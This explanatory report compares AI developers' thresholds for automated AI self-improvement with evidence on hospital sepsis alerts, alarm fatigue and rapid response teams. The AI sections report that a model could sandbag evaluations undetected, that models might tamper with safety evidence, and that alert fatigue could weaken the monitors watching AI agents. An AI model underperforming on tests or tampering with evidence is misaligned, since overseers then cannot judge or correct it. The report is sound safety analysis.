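A May 2026 post on LessWrong, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, centres its criticism on this calculation. It takes "several months" to mean six and rounds the resulting 30 months up to about three years. It calls this estimate charitable because research that had reached five times its old pace would probably speed up to ten or twenty times. It also rejects the leading indicator, arguing that a model that already outperforms the best human researchers is not an early sign.

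This last point is a little harsh, because a superhuman research agent would trigger the halt at once, possibly before it had sped up much research. The post's complaint that nobody can measure either indicator is more damaging. OpenAI does not say how to compare one generation of models with another, or what a research agent has to do to count as superhuman.

Existing measurements are rough. The post cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how quickly algorithms improve for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a roughly threefold spread, and much recent progress has come from later stages of training that are harder to measure. If the estimates for 2024 and a later year were both this uncertain, and their errors were independent, a measured fivefold speed-up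 could mean a true speed-up of anywhere from about two to eleven times. A company could tell that research had accelerated, but not whether it had just passed Anthropic's threshold or was far beyond OpenAI's.

The post proposes to halt when a model's time horizon, as METR measures it, passes two months. A two-month time horizon means that the model succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person two months. A good researcher needs roughly that long to write a paper that a leading machine learning conference would accept. The post describes the exact figure as somewhat arbitrary and says it may even be too permissive, but argues that a concrete commitment is better than a vague one.

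It also proposes that an independent body decide when a model has crossed the line. The safety document for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, reports outside tests of biological and cybersecurity abilities but none of self-improvement. The same was true of the GPT-6 Astra card in September. An independent body seems the stronger of the two proposals. A single number is prone to the problem one interviewed researcher described earlier, that making a red line more concrete can make it a worse measure of the risk behind it. An outside evaluator could weigh several kinds of evidence and would have less to lose than the company by declaring the threshold crossed.

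Neither proposal supplies the missing response, as the post acknowledges. It calls defining safeguards for the Critical level "very high-leverage" work. It also points to a clause that lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a competitor releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to say publicly that it was doing so, remain more protective than the competitor, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

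### Measuring the acceleration

In May, the LessWrong post put the doubling time of METR's time horizons at about 3.5 months and expressed hope that this left roughly two years to prepare.

Two months of full-time work is about 340 hours. At that rate, a model with a three-hour time horizon would be about two years from the proposed line, and one with a 30-hour horizon about one year from it. Both estimates assume that the trend continues and that tests can still measure performance on tasks that long.

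A company could also keep track of how much of its research AI does, but a share of the work is different from a change in speed. Suppose that AI takes over a share $w$ of the work and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their old rate. Research then speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{1-w}.$$

If AI did a quarter of the work, research would go only about 1.33 times as fast. AI would have to do half of the work to double the pace and 80 percent to multiply it by five. The formula can overestimate the speed-up, because experiments also need computing power and time to run, or underestimate it, because AI may do useful research that the staff would never have got round to.

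OpenAI tests its models on research skills rather than measuring the pace of research. It introduced its current tests with GPT-5.6 Sol because one older test was becoming too easy to be useful for comparing strong models, and another turned out to contain problems that models could not solve under the test conditions. The new tests range from debugging experiments to writing fast code for OpenAI's own hardware. Strong results could help show that a model had reached the High threshold, but not that developing a new generation of models now takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

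### OpenAI's High alarm

OpenAI's ratings changed quickly in the autumn. On 3 September it rated GPT-6 Astra below High for self-improvement. One test used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78 percent, which was still below the warning level for High. In another test, Astra had to speed up the training of a small language model. It did better than Sol, but OpenAI cautioned that this did not show Astra could design and run the training of a frontier model.

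Seventy-five days later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below that level. Less than a week before the release, OpenAI had published an account of how its research staff use coding agents. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that this use grew sharply at the company in 2026.

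This rating was an early alarm of the kind that critics want, but it required almost nothing new. At High, OpenAI's framework calls only for High security controls, which OpenAI already needed for the same model because of the model's abilities in biology. OpenAI also rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, which calls for stricter measures. Under the framework, OpenAI needs to have made "significant progress" by this point on the safety research, operations and security that the Critical level will require, but the framework does not specify how much progress, or on what.

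OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of evaluations for Critical abilities in biology and cybersecurity, but not in self-improvement, where it has only evaluations for High and some additional assessments. OpenAI can therefore say that its model has passed the High threshold for self-improvement, but it has no equally clear way to tell how far the model is from Critical.

### What the companies would do at the higher level

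OpenAI's written promise is the firmest, because it commits the company to halting further development. It is unclear how firm the promise would be in practice, because the company read the same words narrowly when Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in August. Exempting safety work made sense for Astra, but it would be more damaging here, because much of the work of studying a self-improving model and building safeguards for it is also AI research, and the company might ask the model to do it.

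Google DeepMind's commitment addresses the danger more directly. The company classifies using a model to automate AI research as a high-risk internal deployment, so managers must approve a safety case before that use begins. It doesn't require a safety case for further development. Its acceleration level applies to a model that "has been used" to speed up progress, so much of the risky use may have happened by the time a model reaches that level. The company tries to address this by setting slightly earlier alert thresholds, which prompt it to draw up a response plan.

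Google DeepMind writes that it may not decide on specific safeguards until a model reaches a threshold. It can also accept weaker security than it recommends if it judges the protection adequate, for example because rivals give similar models the same protection. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the April 2026 version of the framework an improvement but finds that it still relies on the company's judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

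Anthropic rewrote its policy in February and no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards fall behind. It still promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of this kind than any it has already analysed. That would give outsiders some warning even if Anthropic never released the model. But a month is a long time during a rapid acceleration, since at OpenAI's Critical pace it would bring five months of progress.

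### Candidate safeguards

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of what an adequate response would have to achieve. It recommends that any developer crossing the threshold make a strong argument for three claims. The first is that outsiders, including spies from the most capable states, would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. The second is that the same is true of insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. The third is that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

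The second point has no real counterpart in the level 3 safeguards. An AI that can do the work of thousands of researchers gives great power to whoever directs it, so Anthropic suggests an internal usage policy, with monitoring and divided access to prevent any one person from bypassing it. None of this needs a scientific breakthrough. Google DeepMind lists similar measures, such as limiting what a model can do, auditing its work, and passing suspicious behaviour to people for review.

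The response to the third point is still unknown. By the time a model crosses the threshold, AI systems may be doing much of the research on whether AI systems are safe, so Anthropic wants developers to consider whether the models have tampered with the evidence. This is already a practical concern, because OpenAI's Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to. OpenAI's framework suggests assuming that such a model is more capable than its scores indicate, but developers would have to guess how much more.

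Anthropic also writes that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards. Its March 2025 policy had one for models that could fully automate the work of entry-level researchers.

Earlier thresholds would also make a pause easier to promise. Pausing addresses this danger directly, since the harm comes from the speed of research, but a company gives up more by pausing when research is faster. If research is moving at five times the 2024 pace, a developer that pauses for a month while a rival continues falls behind by five months of progress at the 2024 rate, compared with two months if the pace has only doubled. A company that waits for OpenAI's lagging indicator will be deciding whether to keep its promise when breaking it is most tempting.

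## The Epic sepsis model and alarm fatigue in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids, but it is hard to recognise early. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that sepsis contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals. Research cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4 percent rise in mortality. Software that could monitor every patient's records and warn staff early therefore looked attractive.

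Unlike a developer whose AI is speeding up its own research, a hospital knows how to respond to this alarm and has the drugs in stock. But it may lack the staff time to check every alert when most of them are false.

### How the model scores a patient

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software, which 56 percent of American hospitals and health systems used in 2021. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, built from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Every 15 minutes, the model weights information such as a patient's age, test results and medication, and combines it into a score from 0 to 100.

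Karandeep Singh, who led much of the research on the model at the University of Michigan, explains in Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is supposed to be a patient's percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. When the score reaches a threshold, a pop-up warns the doctor or nurse who opens the patient's chart. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan's hospital chose 6. A hospital that Aquino describes in *CAP Today* used 6 in its emergency department and 8 on its wards.

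These thresholds make false alarms unavoidable. Even if the scores were perfectly accurate, 94 of every 100 patients with a score of 6 would not develop sepsis in the next six hours. Hospitals accept this because checking a patient takes little time and missing a case can be fatal.

### The Michigan study

The Epic sepsis model was already in use at hundreds of hospitals when Wong, Otles and colleagues published an independent test of it, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They used the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and compared the model's scores with what happened to the patients.

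Wong and colleagues first measured how well the model ranked patients. The usual measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

They then looked at what happened with the threshold at 6. Their published counts give this table:

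| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18 percent of all stays but caught only 33 percent of sepsis cases. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were right, was 12 percent. Staff who examined each patient at the first alert would have had to examine about eight to find one with sepsis.

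Doctors already knew about many of the sepsis cases the model flagged. Of the 843 flagged patients who had sepsis, only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly. An alert was most likely to help these patients, who made up one in 38 of all patients flagged, with or without sepsis.

### A day on the ward

Averaged over the study's 319 days, these figures come to about 22 newly flagged patients a day, fewer than three of whom had sepsis. About five other patients a day had sepsis but never set off an alert. Roughly every other day, the model flagged a patient whose antibiotics were late.

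*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) is the best guide for a single ward. It reports about 950 alerts a day among roughly 10,000 inpatients, counting at most one per patient per day. At that rate, a ward with 30 patients would get about three alerts a day.

Even three alerts a day can create a lot of work. Suppose that each check takes ten minutes. At eight checks per case, staff would spend 80 minutes to find one patient with sepsis, and more than six hours to find one whose antibiotics are late. If they instead re-examined patients every time the score passed the threshold, to catch sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would need 109 checks per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. That would take about 18 hours.

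The number of alerts can also jump when staff are busiest. When COVID-19 reached the 24 hospitals in early 2020, they cancelled routine operations and the number of inpatients fell by 35 percent. The remaining patients were sicker, and the share setting off an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 percent. Total alerts rose by 43 percent. Michigan's hospital paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. Singh said that even well-resourced hospitals have a limited capacity to respond.

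### Epic's reply and a deeper problem

According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic said the Michigan researchers had used a hypothetical setup with a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. Epic said ward doctors and nurses would want a higher threshold with fewer false alarms, and that each hospital should choose its own. It also argued that the 183 patients counted in the model's favour, since doctors might otherwise have missed them.

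Epic is right that the threshold is a choice, and 183 patients is not a trivial number. But the threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range. It missed two-thirds of the cases, and a higher threshold would have missed more. The AUC of 0.63 also does not depend on which threshold is chosen. Singh was more generous, saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes. Epic had also treated sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

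A model can look accurate by using signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. Kamran and colleagues tested for this in 77,582 stays at Michigan's hospital. The AUC was 0.62 when they counted every score from before a patient met the definition of sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when they also excluded scores from after staff had begun tests or treatment for sepsis. In Howard's terms, most of the information came too late to change a decision.

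Two emergency departments in Houston had a similar experience in 2023. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun, and that the median warning time was zero minutes.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one weighted sum, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' records. By August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still had the original.

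*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same patients over 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, including Michigan's. To make the comparison fair, each version's threshold was set to catch 60 percent of cases. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in the Boston area without showing anyone the scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) did the same at Tufts Medicine, also in the Boston area, but without retraining the model on local records.

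| Hospitals and period | Version | AUC | Cases caught | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–19 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | 2 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tufts Medicine, 2024 | 2 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The studies defined sepsis differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but the second version is clearly better. At the four health systems, it nearly doubled the positive predictive value while catching the same share of cases. Its warnings were also more useful, with the median alert for a true case coming 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff first acted on a suspicion of sepsis, depending on the health system. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC hardly changed when Dutta and colleagues excluded scores from after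 the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures, but it fell to 0.75 when they excluded scores from after the first lactate test, another early step in checking for sepsis.

Most alerts are false, mainly because sepsis is uncommon. At Tufts it occurred in 3.3 percent of stays, and the model's false-positive rate was about 12 percent. That rate would have to fall to about 2 percent, with the same sensitivity, for half of the alerts to be right. Dutta and colleagues found no threshold at which more than half of the alerts were right.

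The table also counts each stay only once, while staff deal with alerts one at a time. Wong and colleagues looked at individual scores and calculated that staff would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues found 24 false alerts for every true one when counting this way, compared with six when counting by stay.

Hospitals also cannot simply copy one another's thresholds. The threshold that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients.

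### How many alarms staff hear

Sepsis alerts are a small part of the noise in a hospital. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports on every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. There were more than 2.5 million in 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but staff heard 187 alarms per bed per day. A nurse looking after two patients would have heard one about every four minutes.

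Specially trained nurses examined 12,671 alarms for dangerous heart rhythms and judged 88.8 percent of them false. Of 168 genuine alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes deadly rhythm, 93 percent were for episodes too short to need treatment.

A month after those recordings, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued a national warning about alarm fatigue. In *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013), it cited more than 560 alarm-related deaths over four years in a Food and Drug Administration database, and 80 in its own. It estimated that 85 to 99 percent of alarms needed no clinical intervention, according to ECRI's *Joint Commission Releases Sentinel Event Alert on Alarm Hazards* (2013). The Joint Commission's own count is probably too low because it relies on voluntary reports. But "alarm-related" is a broad term, and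 the totals do not show how many patients died because staff had stopped paying attention to alarms.

Drew and colleagues describe a death, publicised in 2010, in which a patient's monitor repeatedly warned of a low heart rate before the heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit remembered hearing the alarms, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

### Whether false alarms slow people down

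Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at work in a children's hospital for *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017). In 551 hours of video, 38 nurses received 11,745 alarms, or about 21 an hour. Only 50 required action, according to Becker's Hospital Review, or one every 11 hours. The median response time was 10.4 minutes.

Nurses responded much faster to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, in about a minute, Fierce Healthcare reported in *Alarm fatigue*. They were also faster early in their shifts, when they had only one patient, when they had less than a year's experience, and when they had already responded to an alarm that needed intervention.

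This pattern is consistent with false alarms wearing people down, but it has other possible explanations. Nurses with several patients are busier. Experienced nurses may be better at telling which alarms can wait. A patient who has already needed help is more likely to need it again, so hurrying back makes sense. The researchers observed ordinary shifts and did not assign some nurses more alarms than others, so they could not separate these causes.

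The evidence on sepsis alerts is weaker still. The 2021 Michigan study described a "large burden of alert fatigue", but it inferred this from the number of alerts and did not measure how staff reacted. Singh acknowledged that the 24-hospital study did not quantify fatigue either. Its best evidence is that nurses complained and the hospital paused the alerts.

Researchers have found that alarms are very frequent, that very few need action, and that staff respond slowly to most of them. It is reasonable to infer that the false alarms cause some of the delay, and the deaths make that worth taking seriously. But responding slowly to an alarm that is almost always false can also be good judgement, and nobody knows how much of the ten minutes is due to fatigue and how much to sensible prioritising.

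### Reducing the load

Many unnecessary alarms have ordinary causes, such as factory settings that nobody has adjusted for the patient, or limits set too tightly. If a patient's heartbeat is always irregular, the monitor may sound repeatedly for a condition that staff already know about. Drew and colleagues suggested sounding that alarm only when the irregular rhythm starts or stops. They also wanted monitors to use all the available heart signals, because one weak signal can look like a missed beat.

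Training can also help. The review *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* describes a study in which nurses learned to manage alarms and adjust the settings for each patient. Afterwards, they had fewer false alarms and less alarm fatigue.

Silencing repeat alarms is easier but riskier. Wong and colleagues found that muting sepsis alerts for eight hours after each one greatly reduced their number without making them more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues tried the same rule, the AUC for individual scores fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to guessing. Patients who eventually develop sepsis often set off a false alarm first, and muting the alerts that follow can hide the real one a few hours later.

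### What carries over to AI

An intensive care nurse can hear more alarms in an hour than an AI developer announces in several years, so developers are unlikely to become numb to capability alarms through repetition. Each capability alarm also gets the attention of executives and the press, which few bedside alarms do.

In AI, fatigue would more likely mean that high ratings become routine. Staff who have seen several models released with a High rating and no disaster may start to treat the rating as a formality, especially when it requires almost nothing new, as with OpenAI's High rating for self-improvement in November. Nurses find out within minutes whether an alarm was false, but a developer may never find out whether a rating was, so its staff can stop fearing the rating without good evidence that the danger was small.

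Hospitals can tolerate alarms that are right 12 percent of the time because each check takes minutes. An AI alarm that unreliable could still justify safeguards that take little time or money, but probably not a long pause.

The case for outside testing also applies well to AI models. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the sepsis model based on Epic's own figures, and independent researchers then found that it performed much worse than those figures indicated. They could measure this because hospitals had thousands of sepsis cases to compare with the model's scores. Outside evaluators of AI models have no comparable record of cases, so they can check only a company's tests and reasoning.

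The hospital evidence applies most directly to the automated monitors that developers use on their own AI agents, such as the one that pages OpenAI's staff about Astra. If a monitor pages staff many times a day and is nearly always wrong, they will face the same pressure as nurses to dismiss alerts quickly, raise the threshold or mute repeats. A developer could watch for this by recording how many pages its staff receive, how many are real, and how long staff take to respond.

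## Trials of sepsis alerts and rapid response teams

The studies of Epic's sepsis model measured how often its alerts were right, but even an accurate alert may make no difference to patients. To find out, researchers have to compare patients whose hospital staff received alerts with similar patients whose staff did not. They have done this for sepsis alerts and for an older kind of hospital alarm, in which ward staff call an emergency team to a patient who is getting worse.

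### Emergency teams in 23 hospitals

A cardiac arrest team comes after a patient's heart has stopped, which is often too late. A medical emergency team comes earlier, when the patient's breathing, pulse or blood pressure passes a set limit. Liverpool Hospital in Sydney introduced the first such team in 1989, according to the review *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems in Managing Deteriorating Patients*.

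MERIT, which Ken Hillman and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2005, was the first randomised trial of rapid response teams. Of 23 Australian hospitals, 12 introduced a team and 11 kept only their cardiac arrest teams. Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult than anticipated*, describe how the 12 hospitals prepared. For four months, staff attended lectures and watched videos about when to call the team. The calling criteria were on posters and on every identity badge. They included a pulse above 140 or below 40 and a systolic blood pressure below 90, and staff could also call if they were seriously worried about a patient. The team had to include at least a doctor and a nurse from the emergency department or intensive care.

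These hospitals therefore had a threshold and a response ready to go with it. Over the next six months, the results were:

| Per 1,000 admissions | Hospitals without the new team | Hospitals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to any emergency team | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 |
| Unplanned admissions to intensive care | 4.68 | 4.19 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| Patients with any of these three outcomes | 5.86 | 5.31 |

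Calls nearly tripled, but the differences in outcomes were small enough to be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for the combined outcome ran from about 2.4 fewer events per 1,000 admissions (a fall of about 40 percent) to 1.9 more (a rise of about a third), so MERIT neither showed a benefit nor ruled one out.

Chrysochoou and Gunn think the most likely explanation is that the trial was too small. Hillman and colleagues had calculated that 18 hospitals would probably be enough to detect a 30 percent improvement. They later estimated that they had needed more than 100, because the events were rarer than expected and the hospitals differed more from one another. Patients in the two groups combined also did better during the trial, with cardiac arrests falling from 2.08 to 1.47 per 1,000 admissions.

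The combined outcome was also an awkward measure of success, because most of the events it counted were unplanned admissions to intensive care, and a team that finds a very sick patient on a ward may be right to send them there.

### The detecting side and the responding side

Researchers divide a rapid response system into two main parts. The detecting side, or afferent limb, is the ward staff who watch patients, notice when one meets the criteria and call for help. The responding side, or efferent limb, is the team that answers the call. *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems* explains that the detecting side can fail because staff do not notice, record or act on an abnormal reading. A late call also counts as a failure. An AI developer that saw worrying test results but did not declare a threshold crossed would be failing on the detecting side, however good its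 safeguards were.

Much of the trouble in MERIT was with detection. Among patients who met the calling criteria and later went to intensive care, staff called the team for only 30 percent. *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the protocol for a later trial, reports that fewer than half of the patients who needed urgent intensive care had met the criteria. So out of every 100 such patients, fewer than 50 met the criteria, and staff called the team for fewer than 15 of those.

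The 30 percent figure probably understates how well the staff did, because it leaves out anyone the team treated well enough to keep out of intensive care. Nobody knows how many patients met the criteria and came to no harm. Buist, Harrison and colleagues (2007), in *Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls*, give a lower estimate of missed calls. By their reading of the trial, staff did not call the team in about half of the incidents that led to an unplanned intensive care admission or an unexpected death. Either way, they argue, MERIT could not measure how effective the team was, because the team never saw many of the patients it was meant for.

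### Why nobody called

Buist and colleagues worked at Dandenong Hospital in Australia, where an emergency team had operated since 1996. In 2001 a previously well 47-year-old man died there after chest surgery. For 14 hours after the operation he had a fast pulse and low blood pressure, and he met the criteria for calling the team.

The nurses noticed, wrote down the readings and contacted a junior doctor, who came promptly, started treatment and discussed the case with a more senior colleague. The nurses therefore thought the situation was under control. The four junior doctors responsible for the man during those hours were all worried and knew that he met the criteria, but each passed the problem to the next shift or to someone more senior. Staff also said he looked "too well" for an emergency call.

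Everyone had the information and could have phoned for a response. They didn't, partly because calling meant going over a colleague's head and partly because something was already being done. It can be hard to tell at the time whether such action is adequate.

The hospital began teaching this case to new doctors. It also trained more senior doctors in a simulator and gave intensive care nurses the job of supporting ward staff who were unsure whether to call. Between 2000 and 2005, calls to the team rose from 213 to 311 a year and cardiac arrests fell from 2.4 to 0.66 per 1,000 admissions. Buist and colleagues admit that they had no comparison hospital, and that doctors may have become more willing to agree in advance not to resuscitate dying patients, which would also lower the number of arrests. But they say the improvement took a decade, whereas hospitals in MERIT had four months to prepare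 and six to show results.

Another hospital spent 12 months preparing and had 48.7 team calls per 1,000 patients, according to *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery*. That is 5.6 times the rate in MERIT, although patients recovering from major surgery probably need more calls than average.

Two later analyses of MERIT looked for signs that the team had helped where staff used it. Chen, Bellomo and colleagues (2009), in *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events*, found that cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths were less common where a larger share of calls came early. For every 10 percent increase in that share, there were 2.0 fewer unexpected arrests per 10,000 admissions. Part of this association comes from the definition of an early call, which weakens it as evidence for calling early. An "early" call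 was one not associated with an arrest or a death, so a hospital with fewer arrests for any reason will automatically have a larger share of early calls.

*Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* (Chen, Flabouris and colleagues, 2009) found that, among hospitals with a new team, those that started with the most adverse events improved most. One hospital's rate fell from 15.4 to 5.9 events per 1,000 admissions. However, the starting figures covered only two months, and a hospital that has had an unusually bad two months tends to improve anyway. Hospitals without a new team showed the same pattern for cardiac arrests.

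### A sepsis alert in 45 wards

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2024) reports the SCREEN trial, the largest randomised test of a sepsis alert. The trial followed 60,055 patients in five Saudi hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021. Its alert was much simpler than Epic's model and went off if a patient had at least two of three warning signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure, or reduced alertness.

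The trial had a stepped-wedge design. For the first two months, the software ran on all 45 wards but hid its alerts from staff. Arabi and colleagues then switched on the alerts in five randomly chosen wards, and in another five about every two months, until every ward had them. This design let them compare wards with and without alerts at the same time, and each ward with its own past. The software also recorded the hidden alerts, so they could compare patients whose alerts were shown to staff with patients whose alerts were hidden.

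The disadvantage is that most of the data with visible alerts come from later in the trial, so anything else that changes over time can distort the result. In this trial, that change was COVID-19. Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises medical trials, reports that 11.8 percent of patients in the visible-alert group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2 percent of the others. A larger share of the visible-alert group also had weakened immune systems.

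| Outcome | Alerts visible | Alerts hidden | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | Risk 15% lower |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | Risk 14% lower |
| New drug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | Odds 12% lower |
| Emergency call for cardiac arrest | 1.0% | 0.6% | Odds 24% higher |
| New kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis | 4.5% | 3.6% | Odds 20% higher |
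| New *Clostridioides difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | Odds 30% higher |

The raw death rates were almost identical. The 15 percent reduction (confidence interval 7 to 23 percent) appears only after statistical adjustment for differences between periods and wards. Some adjustment was necessary because the patients with visible alerts were sicker. Arabi and colleagues had also published their method before the trial ended. But the main result depends on how well the adjustment separates the effect of the alert from the effect of the pandemic.

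Staff treated patients differently when they could see the alerts. Within 12 hours of an alert, 14.2 percent of patients had a lactate test, which can show that organs are short of oxygen, compared with 10.3 percent when the alert was hidden. Staff ordered intravenous fluids for 14.4 percent of patients when the alert was visible and 6.8 percent when it was hidden. During their time on the ward, 80.8 percent of patients whose alerts were visible started new antibiotics, compared with 72.2 percent of those whose alerts were hidden.

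These changes are fairly small for such a large effect on deaths. Critical Care Reviews reports one death averted for every 206 patients screened, or about 143 deaths in the visible-alert group. Based on the raw percentages, about 330 more patients in that group had fluids ordered early and about 370 more started antibiotics. It is hard to believe that treating a few hundred more people prevented 143 deaths. Patients who would have had treatment anyway may have received it sooner, or staff may have watched them more closely. The true reduction in deaths may also be smaller than 15 percent.

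The unwanted effects are plausible but uncertain. Antibiotics can lead to *C. difficile*, a bowel infection, so an alert that increases antibiotic use could cause more of these infections. The increase in dialysis is harder to explain, and may come from the alert or from imperfect adjustment for sicker patients. Anyone who trusts the adjusted figure for deaths also has reason to take the adjusted figures for harm seriously.

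### What staff had to do after an alert

SCREEN's alerts came with instructions, which determine whether it tested an alert alone or an alert with a response. When an alert went off, the patient's nurse received a message to notify a doctor and record having done so. The nurse in charge of the ward got the alert on a handheld device. A doctor who opened the patient's file had to assess the patient and record whether the condition looked like sepsis, and the message reappeared until someone on the patient's own team answered it.

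Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, in *Statistical analysis plan for the Stepped-wedge Cluster Randomized trial*, define the intervention as the alert plus "the associated training, feedback, and audit". They wanted nurses to acknowledge alerts within 15 minutes and doctors within 30. Managers could see each ward's figures at any time, and the teams received a report every two weeks.

Doctors at the bedside decided what treatment each patient needed. The hospitals had adopted international sepsis guidelines, which set out what to do in the first hour, but the trial did not check whether doctors followed them. Critical Care Reviews describes a structured response with recommended tests and treatments, which makes the arrangement sound firmer than it was.

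SCREEN tested an alert that required an assessment but did not specify the treatment. Nurses acknowledged 73 percent of alerts and doctors 72 percent. Each ward got the software at the same time as managers began checking whether staff had responded, so the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from each.

An earlier project at a 900-bed Saudi hospital gives some idea of what a firmer response might add. *The impact of a multifaceted intervention including sepsis electronic alert system* (Arabi, Al-Dorzi and colleagues, 2017) describes how the hospital's emergency department first introduced an alert, staff training and a ready-made set of treatment orders. Five months later it added a sepsis response team of an intensive care doctor and a nurse, available day and night.

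| | Before | Alert and order set | Response team added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who received all four recommended steps | 19% | 45% | 69% |
| Average time to antibiotics | 4.8 hours | 3.0 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Patients already in septic shock | 75% | 49% | 16% |
| Deaths in hospital | 48% | 31% | 17% |

The team seems to have substantially improved how reliably patients got the recommended care. The fall in deaths is much less certain, because the third row shows that the mix of patients changed. Septic shock is the most dangerous form of sepsis, and a hospital that starts looking for sepsis finds milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment doesn't improve. After adjustment, the odds of death were 29 percent lower with the team than before the project began. Neither the change after the alert was introduced nor the further change after the team was added was statistically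 significant by itself, so the study cannot show that the team saved lives beyond the effect of the alert.

### TREWS and the comparison of fast with slow

Some of the most encouraging results come from TREWS, a sepsis alert that researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive care doctors. It uses machine learning to estimate each patient's risk and tries to account for other illnesses that look like sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that it caught 82 percent of sepsis cases at five hospitals. Staff recorded an assessment for 89 percent of its alerts, and for 73 percent within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of the patients they assessed, so they checked fewer than three patients for each case, compared with about eight for Epic's original model at Michigan.

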